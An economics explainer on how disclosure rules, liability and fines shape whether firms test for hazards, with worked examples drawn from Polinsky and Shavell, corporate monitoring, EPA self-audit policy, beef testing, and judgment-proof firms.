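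Write π(*h*) for the firm's profit when buyers believe that the harm is *h*. It falls as *h* rises. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must reveal *h*, and buyers assume average harm from a firm that says nothing, because it cannot have tested. A test is therefore worth

E( π(*h*) ) − π( E(*h*) )

to the firm, where E means the average. This is positive. After any result, the firm could change its price by exactly as much as buyers' expected harm had changed. It would then sell the same quantity as before, at the same average price, so its average profit would be the same as without the test. It can usually do better by selling more when the harm is low and less when it is high.

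The tin of paint from the first section costs $4 to make and is equally likely to do no damage or $6 of damage. If buyers knew the paint was harmless, the firm would sell no tins at $14 and one more for each dollar it cut from the price. Without a test, buyers expect $3 of damage, and the firm does best to sell 3.5 tins at $7.50, for a profit of $12.25. If a test shows the paint is harmless, the firm sells 5 tins at $9 and earns $25. If the test shows the paint is harmful, the firm sells 2 tins at $6 and earns $4. The average profit with a test is $14.50, so the test is worth $2.25 to the firm.

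The test is worth $4.50 to society, twice its value to the firm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this ratio always holds with a straight-line demand curve like this one, because the firm cannot collect the whole benefit from its customers. However, their figure for society assumes that everyone who values the product at more than its production cost plus its harm will get it, and the firm's price is too high for that. At the firm's prices, the test would add only about $3.38 to the combined gains of the firm and its customers, and the firm would receive two-thirds of that.

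### A test that is worth more to the firm

A test can also be worth more to the firm than to society. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, production costs nothing. Nine in ten buyers value the product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The harm has an 80% chance of being 4 and a 20% chance of being 6, so the average is 4.4.

Without a test, all buyers should have the product, since even the low-value buyers gain 0.6 on average. With a test, each low-value buyer can avoid a loss of 1 by not buying the product when the harm is 6. The test is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 per buyer to society.

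The firm gains a different amount from the test, 0.22. If it does not test, it charges 0.6, the most that low-value buyers will pay, sells to everyone, and earns 0.6. (Charging 2.6 and selling only to the high-value buyers would earn 0.26.) If the test finds harm of 4, the firm charges 1, sells to everyone, and earns 1. If the test finds harm of 6, the firm charges 1, sells only to the high-value buyers, and earns 0.1. Its average profit with the test is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is 0.22 more than without it.

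The extra 0.04 comes from the high-value buyers. When the firm sells to everyone, it has to set a price that low-value buyers will accept, so each high-value buyer pays 2 less than she is willing to. When the harm is 6, the firm sells only to high-value buyers and charges the most they will pay, so it also gets that 2 from each of them. The harm is 6 in 20% of cases and high-value buyers are 10% of all buyers, so the average gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04. If a test costs 0.2, the firm will run it even under mandatory disclosure, although the test leaves society worse off.

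### What the right to stay silent adds

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers have to guess what silence means. Call the harm they infer from it *h*ₛ. A firm that has tested reveals the result if *h* is below *h*ₛ and otherwise keeps quiet. If *u* is the fraction of silent firms that never tested, buyers who reason correctly will infer

*h*ₛ = *u* E(*h*) + (1 − *u*) E( *h* | *h* ≥ *h*ₛ ).

The last term is the average harm among the firms that are hiding something. It is above the overall average, so *h*ₛ is too. As with the houses, firms hiding bad results can pass as untested, which makes untested firms look worse than average.

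A test is now worth

E( max( π(*h*), π(*h*ₛ) ) ) − π(*h*ₛ)

to the firm. This is more than it was worth under mandatory disclosure, for two reasons. The first term is larger because a firm with a bad result can earn π(*h*ₛ) instead of π(*h*). The amount subtracted is smaller because buyers now suspect a firm that has not tested.

To see the size of each effect in the same example, suppose that a test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1, so that only the first half test. Buyers then expect harm of about 4.67 from a firm that discloses nothing, and such a firm can charge only 0.33. A firm that tests has an 80% chance of earning 1, and otherwise it stays silent and earns 0.33. The test is worth 0.53 to it, compared with 0.22 under mandatory disclosure. Only about 0.05 of the difference comes from the chance to hide a bad result. The other 0.27 or so comes from buyers' suspicion of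 firms that have not tested. Much of the incentive to test under voluntary disclosure is therefore the chance to escape that suspicion.

### Which rule is better

Polinsky and Shavell argue that if firms' knowledge is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better for society than voluntary disclosure. Buyers make better decisions because they learn bad test results as well as good ones, and they do not wrongly suspect firms that have not tested of hiding bad results. However, firms might test more if disclosure is voluntary. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples, with a different rule better for society in each. The examples differ only in that the harm is more likely to be high in the second.

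| | 20% chance that harm is 6 | 75% chance that harm is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to society if buyers learn the result | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| Value of a test to the firm, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test, mandatory disclosure | Those with a cost of 0.2 | None |
| Firms that test, voluntary disclosure | Those with a cost of 0.2 | Those with a cost of 0.2 |
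| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the same firms test whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. The only effect of making it voluntary is that firms can hide bad results, so low-value buyers lose money on products that do harm of 6. In the second example, no firm tests if it has a duty to disclose the results. If disclosure is voluntary, the firms with cheap tests run them, and when one finds harm of 4, low-value buyers purchase a product they would otherwise have avoided.

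The second example favours voluntary disclosure because hiding the bad results does no damage. Low-value buyers don't buy from a silent firm, and high-value buyers gain from the product even if the harm is 6. If silence misled some people into buying, voluntary disclosure would be better only if the benefit of the extra testing outweighed their losses. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

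Voluntary disclosure helps society in this model only by revealing that some products are safer than people thought. Firms keep the extra hazards they discover secret, and they can't fix them because the model assumes that products can't be made safer after testing. In practice, a heater company that could replace its thermostats might do so after a bad test result without telling anyone. Whether it would depends, as before, on how much of the harm it bears.

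The model also assumes that the buyers suffer the harm. If the heaters endangered only the neighbours, selfish buyers would not care what the tests found, and a duty to tell buyers would have little effect on testing.

### How liability changes the comparison

Polinsky and Shavell find that negligence liability leaves their conclusions unchanged. The firm chooses its level of care before it learns *h* and takes the care the court requires, so it owes its customers no damages. The customers still bear the harm and want to know about it. Either disclosure rule may be better, just as without liability.

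Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect. The firm compensates customers for any harm, so the amount they are willing to pay doesn't depend on what the firm says about it. The firm still wants to know how much harm to expect, because it now bears the cost. In the first example, a strictly liable firm that has not tested charges 5, sells to everyone, and expects to pay 4.4 in compensation. If it tests and finds harm of 6, it charges 7 and sells only to high-value buyers, whether or not it discloses the result. The test is worth 0.22 to the firm, just as it was under mandatory disclosure.

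The earlier result that strict liability gives a firm the right incentive to investigate may not hold when the findings change the price. The test may then be worth more or less to the firm than to society, because customers gain or lose too.

Under strict liability, customers may need information if they can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the firm would then want to tell them even bad news. It pays for the harm that customers fail to prevent and loses sales if the product is troublesome to use, so it wants them to take the necessary precautions and no others. But full compensation would make customers careless, so the law would have to deny it to those who did not take reasonable care.

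### If the state could order the tests

Polinsky and Shavell remark that testing and disclosure would not conflict if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. It could order the right tests and then require firms to publish the results. In practice, regulators order only some tests, such as tests of bicycle brakes.

The regulator does not know *k*. In the second example, testing is worthwhile for firms that can do it for 0.2 but not for those that must spend 1. If the regulator ordered every firm to test, the average cost would be 0.6 and welfare would fall to −0.225, far worse than if nobody tested.

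### What the result depends on

The state can enforce a duty to disclose only if, as Polinsky and Shavell assume, it can sometimes find out what a firm knows. The better other firms comply, the more a firm gains by cheating, because buyers then assume that a silent firm has no findings to disclose. In the first example, a firm that finds harm of 6 would earn 0.1 by admitting it and 0.6 by pretending that it had not tested. If the state catches one such firm in ten, the fine has to be above 5 to deter cheating, which is more than eight times what an untested firm earns.

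A larger penalty for concealment may not increase disclosure if the money goes to the buyer. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that sellers disclose less often when damages are higher or courts are more likely to detect concealment. Buyers who may receive compensation later will pay more for an asset when its seller is silent, so more sellers stay silent. A seller can also avoid liability by not acquiring the information.

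Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can discover what a firm knows but private auditors cannot, so a firm that has not tested can't hire an auditor to certify its ignorance. They acknowledge some tension between these assumptions but point out that the state can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. If certificates of ignorance were possible, every untested firm would get one, and buyers would know that any silent firm without one was hiding bad news. Voluntary disclosure would then work just like mandatory disclosure.

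A buyer's direct question could have the same effect as a duty to disclose. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a seller loses the right to stay silent if the buyer asks whether it has investigated and found something bad, and the law requires a truthful answer. Disclosure is therefore voluntary only if the law lets sellers lie in reply, which seems hard to defend for a product that might start fires.

Firms must also be able to prove good results, for example by publishing them with an endorsement from a reputable laboratory. Otherwise buyers would not believe a firm that claimed its heaters were safe. Grossman shows that a firm that can't prove its product is sound can sometimes offer a warranty instead, promising to pay if the product breaks down. Customers will suspect a firm that offers less than full cover. For a dangerous product, a full warranty would amount to accepting strict liability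 by contract.

Each firm in the model has its own product and its own hazard. If several companies buy the same thermostat, a bad test result at one will also frighten its rivals' customers, and a good result will reassure them. The company that pays for the test then receives only part of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell left out this case to isolate the effect of disclosure.

The model also assumes that buyers are properly suspicious of silence. Brendel reviewed field and laboratory studies of voluntary disclosure and found that buyers systematically fail to recognise silence as a sign of bad quality, especially in complicated markets, while sellers mostly respond sensibly to this. In the first example, if buyers always assumed average harm from a silent firm, a test would be worth 0.32 to the firm under voluntary disclosure, compared with 0.53 if buyers were suspicious and 0.22 under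 mandatory disclosure. The remaining advantage over mandatory disclosure comes entirely from hiding bad results.

### Sellers who already suspect something

Shavell's 1994 result assumes that before any survey, the seller knows no more about the house than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat consider an owner who has lived there for ten years and suspects it has defects. They find that in this case, mandatory disclosure no longer gives sellers the right incentives.

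A duty to disclose survey results can lead the wrong homeowners to commission surveys. Suppose a survey is useful mainly because it leads someone to fix wet ground, so the owners who should commission one are those with damp cellars. If they must disclose the results, these owners avoid surveys so that buyers can't tell their houses from other unsurveyed ones. Owners with dry cellars commission surveys they don't need, to show buyers that their cellars are dry. Manufacturers might behave in the same way, with those that have the most worrying complaints testing the least.

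In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure, because a seller who is allowed to hide a survey showing wet ground will hide it, and nobody will fix the ground. Voluntary disclosure can be better in some of their extensions. Buyers might take precautions without knowing whether there is a problem, for instance by treating a whole property for termites. The seller might also make improvements herself before the sale, so a survey can be useful even if she never shows it to anyone.

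Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a third rule, under which the seller must reveal what she knows, but only after the contract is signed. Because disclosure can no longer lose her the sale, she has more reason to investigate than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, but less than if she never had to disclose. The buyer still learns about the water in time to install drains. But a buyer who receives bad news may try to resell the house before others find out, so Bar-Gill and Porat suggest requiring disclosure before any early resale.

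### Testing over time and the choice of test

In the models so far, a firm tests once or not at all. In Lee and Marinovic (2023), *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, a manager who cares about the share price can gather information continuously and may hide bad news. Investors grow more suspicious the longer he says nothing, so the price drifts down. At first he doesn't try to learn more, but once the price is far enough below what he thinks the firm is worth, he starts searching for good news to correct it.

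Lee and Marinovic then add a date on which the manager must reveal everything he knows. He stops searching shortly before that date, because he has little time left to benefit from what he might learn. More frequent reporting dates therefore reduce search and its cost. But more search can lead the manager to invest more in the firm's quality, because he expects to be able to prove that the investment worked. The best frequency depends on how costly such investment is. The model suggests that a firm might postpone tests until just after a report is due, but it is about share prices, so we can't use it to work out how often a manufacturer should report on safety.

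Firms can also choose which test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who do not know the quality of their product and choose which test to buy and which results to disclose. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard needed to pass. A customer may therefore learn that a heater passed a fire test but not how narrowly, because the maker may never have bought a test that measures the margin.

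### Evidence on whether disclosure duties reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell write that "some observers" worry that disclosure duties discourage testing, but they do not measure the effect. The one empirical study in their list of closely related literature, Mathios (2000), examines how a change from voluntary to mandatory disclosure affected consumers' choices of salad dressing. Manufacturers presumably already knew what was in their dressings, so the study provides little evidence about the incentive to test. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from healthcare, education and finance, including how published quality measures affect consumers and sellers. Most of that evidence also concerns what happens after someone has measured quality.

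A direct study would compare how much firms tested before and after a disclosure duty took effect, preferably alongside similar firms the duty did not cover. Researchers would need records of the tests that firms had kept private before the change. If they counted only published results, a duty that made firms publish results they would otherwise have hidden could appear to increase testing even if firms were testing less.

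## Duties to fix, recall or report what is found

A duty to tell customers leaves the heater company more choice than a duty to repair the fault, recall the heaters or report itself to a regulator. The working model treated all these duties as a single cost, *K*, and mostly left out the side effects of searching. For example, a company that monitors its staff for crimes also deters some crimes, and a company that audits its own pollution creates records that a regulator may find.

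### Monitoring employees

American law makes a company criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit, even if they disobeyed explicit instructions. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give two main reasons for holding the company liable as well as the employee. Employees often can't afford a fine as large as the harm they did, and a company can often watch its staff more cheaply than the government can.

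Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring deters some offences, because employees know the company is more likely to catch them. But it also produces evidence of the offences that still happen, which makes the government more likely to punish the company for them.

Garoupa (2000), in *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives*, puts the problem into a formal model, and a simpler version is enough to see how it works. Write *m* for the amount of monitoring, *n*(*m*) for the number of offences, *s*(*m*) for the chance that the government punishes the company for each one, and *F* for the fine. The company expects to pay *n*(*m*)*s*(*m*)*F*. A little more monitoring changes this by

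( *n*′(*m*)*s*(*m*) + *n*(*m*)*s*′(*m*) ) *F*.

The first term is negative because monitoring reduces the number of offences, and the second is positive because monitoring makes punishment more likely. The fine multiplies both terms, so a higher fine adds more to whichever effect is already larger.

Suppose a haulage company's drivers illegally dump waste ten times a year. The government punishes the company for 10% of offences and fines it $100,000 each time, so the company expects to pay $100,000 a year in fines. If it monitors the drivers, they dump waste only six times a year, but the chance that each offence is punished rises to 30%. Its expected fines therefore rise to $180,000 a year.

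Suppose monitoring also stops the drivers stealing fuel, which saves the company 100 a year after the cost of monitoring. Monitoring adds 80 to the company's expected fines, so the company comes out 20 ahead and monitors. If the government doubles the fine, monitoring adds 160. The company then stops monitoring, and the drivers go back to dumping waste ten times a year.

A higher fine would have the intended effect if monitoring prevented more offences. If monitoring cut offences to two a year, the company would expect to pay 60 in fines, compared with 100 without monitoring, and doubling the fine would double that saving. Because monitoring triples the chance that an offence is punished, it reduces the company's expected fines only if it prevents more than two-thirds of offences.

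Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from measures that make an offence harder or less rewarding without making punishment more likely, such as locks on the waste tanks. A higher fine always gives the company more reason to buy locks, so a company facing very heavy fines might spend more on locks and less on finding out what its drivers do.

A company may also have trouble convincing its staff that it will report them. Once a driver has dumped the waste, it is too late to deter him, and reporting him exposes the company to a fine. Drivers who understand this will not believe the company's threat to report them. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that ordinary strict liability cannot solve this problem, but that it can be solved by penalising companies that fail to investigate and report.

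### Lower fines for companies that monitor

Arlen and Kraakman recommend high fines, with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. For each offence the government punishes, even a company that does all three should pay the harm divided by the chance of punishment. Suppose each load of waste a haulage company dumps does 30 of harm, and the chance of punishment is 30% if the company monitors and 10% if it does not. The company should then pay 100 per punished offence if it monitors and 300 if it does not.

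The company's expected fines are then 180 with monitoring and 300 without. Monitoring saves it 120, which equals the harm the four prevented offences would have done. Waiving all fines for a company that monitors would also persuade it to monitor, but it would then pay nothing for the six remaining offences and might run more lorries than it should.

Garoupa calculates how much a company should pay for an offence that it reports itself. In the model, a company has to offer higher wages to employees who expect to pay fines, so it cares about the employee's fine as well as its own. Suppose the government has a 20% chance of discovering an offence unaided, and would then fine the company 500 and the employee 50, which is all he has. If the company keeps quiet, the two together expect to lose 110. If it reports him, he is certain to lose 50, so fining the company 60 keeps their total loss at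 110, and together they gain nothing by hiding the offence.

If the government had only a 5% chance of discovering the offence, they would expect to lose 27.5 by keeping quiet. The company's fine would have to be −22.5, so the government would have to pay the company 22.5 for reporting. Garoupa expects this to be the usual case. Arlen and Kraakman reject such payments, partly because a company could encourage a crime, profit from it, then collect a reward for reporting it.

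The United States has adopted some of this approach. Since 1991, its sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies with compliance programmes, and Arlen (2022) describes a system that combines broad corporate liability with rewards for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. She credits this system with helping the United States reach more criminal settlements with large companies than any other country. The settlements suggest that companies report crimes they know about, but are weaker evidence that companies look for crimes.

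A government that rewards monitoring must also be able to tell whether it is real. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about whether compliance programmes work, and that companies therefore adopt largely cosmetic ones. The haulage company would be tempted to do this, because a programme that convinced the court but changed nothing else would leave it with ten offences, a 10% chance of punishment and the lower fine of 100. It would expect to pay 100 a year, compared with 180 if it really monitored its drivers.

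### Auditing a factory's pollution

A company may also break the law without anyone in it knowing. During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this to the state, which then used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the state's regulator would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

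Their model concerns a company that pollutes but doesn't know how much, or how to stop it. The company learns both from an audit. But the audit also makes the regulator more likely to discover any pollution the company leaves unfixed, because auditors write reports and employees who take part may reveal the findings.

Suppose a factory has one of two equally likely problems. It has either a leaking valve, which does 100 of harm and costs 40 to fix, or a cracked drain under the building, which does 60 of harm and costs 200 to fix. Society is best off if the factory fixes the valve but leaves the drain alone. Fixing the valve yields a net gain of 60, and there is a one-in-two chance that the valve is the problem, so an audit is worth 30 to society before subtracting its own cost.

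Suppose also that the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the problem if the factory has done an audit and a 15% chance if it has not. For an audited factory to make the right repairs, its expected fine must equal the harm, so the fine has to be 333 for the valve and 200 for the drain. A factory that does no audit then expects to pay 40 in fines. A factory that does one pays 40 to fix the valve or expects to pay 60 in fines for the drain, an average of 50, so the audit leaves it 10 worse off.

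This loss has two causes. If the problem is the valve, the audit saves the factory only 10, because without an audit it would expect to pay 50 in fines, not the full 100 of harm. If the problem is the drain, the audit raises the expected fine from 30 to 60 without reducing the pollution. Shavell's favourable result for strict liability does not apply here, because in his model investigating does not make a lawsuit more likely.

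A negligence rule removes the second effect, because a factory that sensibly leaves the drain alone owes nothing. The audit is then worth 5 to the factory, still much less than 30.

### Fines that restore the incentive to audit

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine a factory more if it has not done an audit. With fines of 667 for the valve and 400 for the drain, an unaudited factory pays 80 on average. An audited factory still faces the lower fines and pays 50 on average, so the audit saves it 30, which is also what the audit is worth to society. The lower fines apply whether or not the factory repairs or reports what it finds.

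The regulator often won't know whether a factory has done an audit, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three indirect signs. The first is how the regulator discovered the problem. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing document 70% of the time when it catches an audited company and 20% of the time when it catches an unaudited one. It should fine a company one and a third times the harm if it finds such a document and eight times the harm if it does not. Each company's expected fine then equals the harm it does. (The article says "one-third", but the sums work only with one and a third.) Viscusi's mock jurors did roughly the opposite when they punished a car maker more heavily for having analysed the risk.

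The regulator could instead reward disclosure, so that a factory would pay 60 if it reported its cracked drain and 400 if the regulator caught it. A factory whose audit found the crack would report it, since keeping quiet would cost 120 on average. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might report only minor violations, hoping the regulator will then look less hard for serious ones.

Their last proposal, "inverse negligence", punishes a company for failing to find a problem that it would have fixed. The fine for the leaking valve would rise from 333 to about 867. An audited factory never pays this, because it has already fixed the valve. The regulator has to know roughly what repairs cost, so that it can distinguish problems the company would have fixed, like the valve, from those it would not, like the drains.

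All these schemes also require the regulator to know how much an audit increases the chance of discovery. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking companies for statistics, since companies are the ones complaining about this effect. They think a single company would have little reason to lie in an industry-wide survey. This seems optimistic if a trade association coordinates the answers.

### Confessing to a known violation

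The reward for disclosure resembles an earlier proposal by Kaplow and Shavell (1994), but their violators already know what they have done. Suppose a factory owner has secretly poured solvent into a river and faces a 15% chance of a fine of 667. His expected fine is about 100, so he will confess if the regulator offers to accept slightly less than that from anyone who does. The offer makes pouring solvent barely more attractive, saves the regulator the cost of investigating him, and spares him the risk of the larger fine.

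An owner who has not audited his factory has nothing to report. If the regulator keeps the original fines of 333 and 200 but lets a factory that reports a cracked drain pay 60, the audit is still worth −10, because an audited factory already expected to pay 60 for the drain. The discount encourages audits only if the regulator also raises the fines for companies it catches.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also expect the regulator to save less when companies have to search. Some companies will rightly decide that an audit is not worth its cost, so they will have nothing to report. The regulator must still inspect them, because otherwise no company would take the threat of a fine seriously.

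### Recalls that miss some of the heaters

Some owners have moved house or ignore the recall letter, so in practice a recall prevents only some of the remaining harm, not all of it as the working model assumed. Suppose a recall of the heaters still costs 300 but reaches only three-quarters of them, preventing 750 of the 1,000 of harm. With a 10% chance of a fault, detection is then worth 45 to society, compared with 70 if the recall reached every heater.

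If the company remains liable for fires in heaters that nobody returned, a recall saves it only three-quarters of its share of the harm. If announcing the recall ends that liability, the company saves the whole share.

| Borne share λ | Value of detection if the company remains liable for unreturned heaters | Value if the recall ends its liability | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
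| 1 | 45 | 70 | 45 |

A company that bears all the harm has the right incentive to search if it remains liable, and too strong an incentive if it does not. For a company that bears 60%, ending the liability partly makes up for its otherwise weak incentive to search, but also removes its reason to recover the missing heaters. If spending another 50 would recover all of them, a company still liable for 60% of the harm would do so to save 150.

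Several economists, including Hua and Spier in 2011, have modelled what a manufacturer does when it learns of a danger after the sale. The survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* compares a duty to warn with strict liability. Under the duty to warn, a firm that learns of a serious hazard must tell its customers, who then stop using the product. The firm owes them nothing further. Under strict liability, customers expect full compensation and keep using the product, so the firm has to buy it back. The survey favours the duty to warn because it avoids the cost of lawsuits.

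This ranking assumes that the firm learns of the hazard without trying, and it can reverse if learning takes effort. Suppose a heater is worth $50 to its owner, there is a 10% chance of a fault that would do $200 of harm, and contacting an owner costs $5. If the duty to warn covers only what the company knows, an ignorant company pays nothing, while an informed one expects to pay 50 cents a heater for warnings. Under strict liability, an ignorant company expects to pay $20 a heater for fires, while an informed one expects to pay $5.50 to contact owners and buy the heaters back. Finding out is then worth $14.50 a heater to the company, and the same to society.

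Spier's result that companies offer too little to buy back dangerous products weakens this conclusion. According to the survey, some owners in her model value the product more than others, and the company is the only buyer, so it keeps its offer low and some owners refuse. A company that will recover fewer heaters has less to gain from learning about the fault.

### What companies told the Environmental Protection Agency

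In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced an audit policy to encourage companies to find and report their own violations. EPA fines combine the money a company saved by breaking the law with a "gravity" component that punishes the violation itself. Under the 2000 revision of the policy, the agency waived the gravity component if a company found the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 21 days, generally corrected it within 60 days, and cooperated. It waived 75% of that component if the company found the violation some other way. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify.

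By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, and the EPA presented this as a success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 completed disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, involving about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations that the EPA had pursued in its usual way.

| | Disclosed under the audit policy | EPA administrative cases | EPA cases in the civil courts |
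|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to report, notify or keep records | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Companies mostly disclosed missing paperwork. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites, of which 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Such failures can matter, since firefighters need to know where the acid is, but the fines suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious than others under the same laws. For most of the provisions that companies most often disclosed breaking, the average fine was lower than in the EPA's own administrative cases.

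The design of the discount might explain this pattern. A company that discloses a violation avoids the gravity part of the fine but still pays the rest. On average, it saves money by disclosing only if the EPA's chance of discovering the violation unaided is greater than the share of the fine it would still pay. Gravity made up 98% of GTE's fine, so disclosing was worthwhile if the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding the batteries. A company that had saved a lot of money by not treating its waste water might owe half its fine for those savings, so it would disclose only if it thought the EPA had more than a 50% chance of catching it.

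Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data can't rule out. Missing forms may cost companies less to find than leaks. Companies may report minor violations to the EPA to distract it from major ones. They may also fear lawsuits from neighbours, who generally have a stronger case over an illegal discharge than over a form that the company has since filed.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how many audits companies carried out. The EPA's files don't include companies that found a leak, fixed it and told no one, although the policy's aim was to stop such leaks. They also leave out companies that found a leak and left it, and those that decided not to look. The disclosures therefore can't show whether the policy led companies to search more. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey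 in 1999 of a small number of companies that had disclosed violations, so it can't show this either. Most of those companies were pleased with the experience.

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if the authorities had recently taken enforcement action against them, which fits the working model's account of outside discovery. They also found that facilities improved their compliance after disclosing. This is encouraging, although managers who had already decided to clean up may have been the most willing to disclose.

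Guerrero and Innes measured pollution instead of disclosures, so their results could in principle reflect audits that companies kept to themselves. They compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003, when many states passed laws protecting companies that audited themselves. Laws that kept audit documents confidential, or gave limited immunity from penalties, tended to reduce toxic pollution. More sweeping immunity increased it, which they attribute to companies having less reason to prevent pollution. The state laws may have coincided with other changes, but the pattern agrees with the theory that companies need protection from the extra punishment an audit brings, while still having to pay for the harm they do.

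### Slaughterhouses that did not want grinders to test

In all these examples, the company that decides whether to search also pays for what it finds. But in the beef trade, a customer's test can impose the larger cost on its supplier. Hamburger makers often mix trimmings from several slaughterhouses. Federal policy treats ground beef containing the dangerous bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 as adulterated, so a hamburger maker that finds the bacterium must cook or destroy the meat. If the bacteria came from one slaughterhouse's trimmings, that slaughterhouse may have to recall meat it sold to other hamburger makers.

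In 2009 Michael Moss reported in *The New York Times* that many large slaughterhouses would sell only to grinders that agreed not to test their shipments for the bacterium. His sources were officials at two large grinding companies. Costco said that the meat company Tyson would not supply it because Costco tested for the bacterium. Tyson replied that it did not and could not forbid testing, but thought a second test unnecessary because it already tested its own trimmings.

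A grinder might accept such a condition in return for a discount. In a made-up example, a contaminated batch would do 1,000 of harm to the people who ate it, and the grinder and the slaughterhouse would each have to pay 100 of this. If the grinder tests the meat, it avoids paying 100 but loses 10 by destroying its share, so it gains 90. The slaughterhouse also avoids paying 100 but spends 300 on a recall, so it loses 200. A discount of between 90 and 200 per contaminated batch would therefore leave both better off than if the grinder tested. The people who eat the meat would bear the other 800 of harm but have no part in the bargain.

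In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture required shops and plants that grind raw beef to record where each batch came from, but did not require them to test it. Investigators can use such records to trace an outbreak to a slaughterhouse even if no grinder has tested the meat, so the slaughterhouse gains less by forbidding grinders to test.

Moss's report does not show how common these agreements were or how many contaminated batches testing would have caught. He could find out about the agreements only because a slaughterhouse has to tell its customers not to test, and some of those customers were willing to talk. A company that decides not to test its own product needs no one else's agreement, so outsiders are less likely to learn of the decision.

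## Capped liability and penalties that fall with proof of testing

Fines and damages influence how hard a company looks for hazards only up to the amount it can pay. A defendant that cannot pay everything a court orders is *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person will treat the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of damage, because that is all they can lose.

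### Companies that cannot pay

The strictly liable heater company that has not yet sold any heaters faces a 10% chance of a fault that would do 1,000 of harm (in thousands of dollars), and a different thermostat costs 300. Investigating was worth 70 to the company when it could pay for all the fires. If its assets are only 400, investigating is worth 0.1 × (400 − 300) = 10. If its assets are below 300, investigating is worth nothing, because the company would rather risk losing them all than pay for a different thermostat.

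A lack of assets also affects which hazards a company looks for. Suppose a company with assets of 500 can afford to look for only one of two faults, either of which would cost 300 to fix. The first has a 4% chance of existing and would do 500 of harm. The second has a 1% chance of existing and would do 10,000 of harm. Looking for the first is worth 8 to the company and 8 to society. Looking for the second is worth 97 to society but only 2 to the company, because the company can't lose more than its 500 in assets. The company therefore looks for the less harmful fault.

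Shavell's article covers which activities firms take up and how much care they take, but not what they learn about hazards. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on making it safe, because it can lose no more than its assets. A negligence rule reduces this underspending on safety. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and halves a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of harm. A strictly liable company takes it only if its assets are at least 600, because the precaution reduces its expected liability by 5% of its assets. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which reduces its expected liability by 10% of its assets, so assets of 300 are enough.

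These figures use Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. If the precaution costs money, a company that later goes bankrupt has in effect paid for part of it with money its victims would have received. The strictly liable company then takes the precaution once its assets reach about 570. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that Shavell's comparison of the two rules depends on treating care as effort. The same reasoning applies to spending on tests, which also leaves less for victims.

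### Testing in stages

A company with limited liability can often test a product for as long as it likes before launching it. Poggi and Strulovici model how long such a company chooses to test. Suppose a company has designed a home battery that is either safe or certain to cause fires. The company has a private estimate, θ, of the chance that the battery is hazardous. It can run tests at a cost of *c* a month, and the results add up to a running score, *X*. The score tends to rise if the battery is hazardous and fall if it is safe, but it also moves at random, so a few weeks of good results are only weak evidence that the battery is safe.

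The company can stop testing at any time, and its best strategy is to set two limits on the score. It launches the battery if the score falls to the lower limit, the *launch threshold*, and abandons it if the score rises to the upper limit, the *abandonment threshold*. It keeps testing while the score is between the two.

Launching earns the company a profit of π. If the battery then causes fires, the company pays a penalty, ψ, which may depend on the score at launch but cannot exceed a cap, *l*. The company chooses its thresholds to maximize the average of

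*d*(π − *y*ψ(*X*)) − *c*τ,

where *d* is 1 if it launches and 0 if it does not, *y* is 1 if the battery is hazardous and 0 if it is safe, and τ is the number of months spent testing. For society, the benefit of a launch is β and the harm from a hazardous battery is *L*, which is larger than *l*. The regulator learns the score only if there are fires, and it cannot punish a company that launched recklessly but was lucky.

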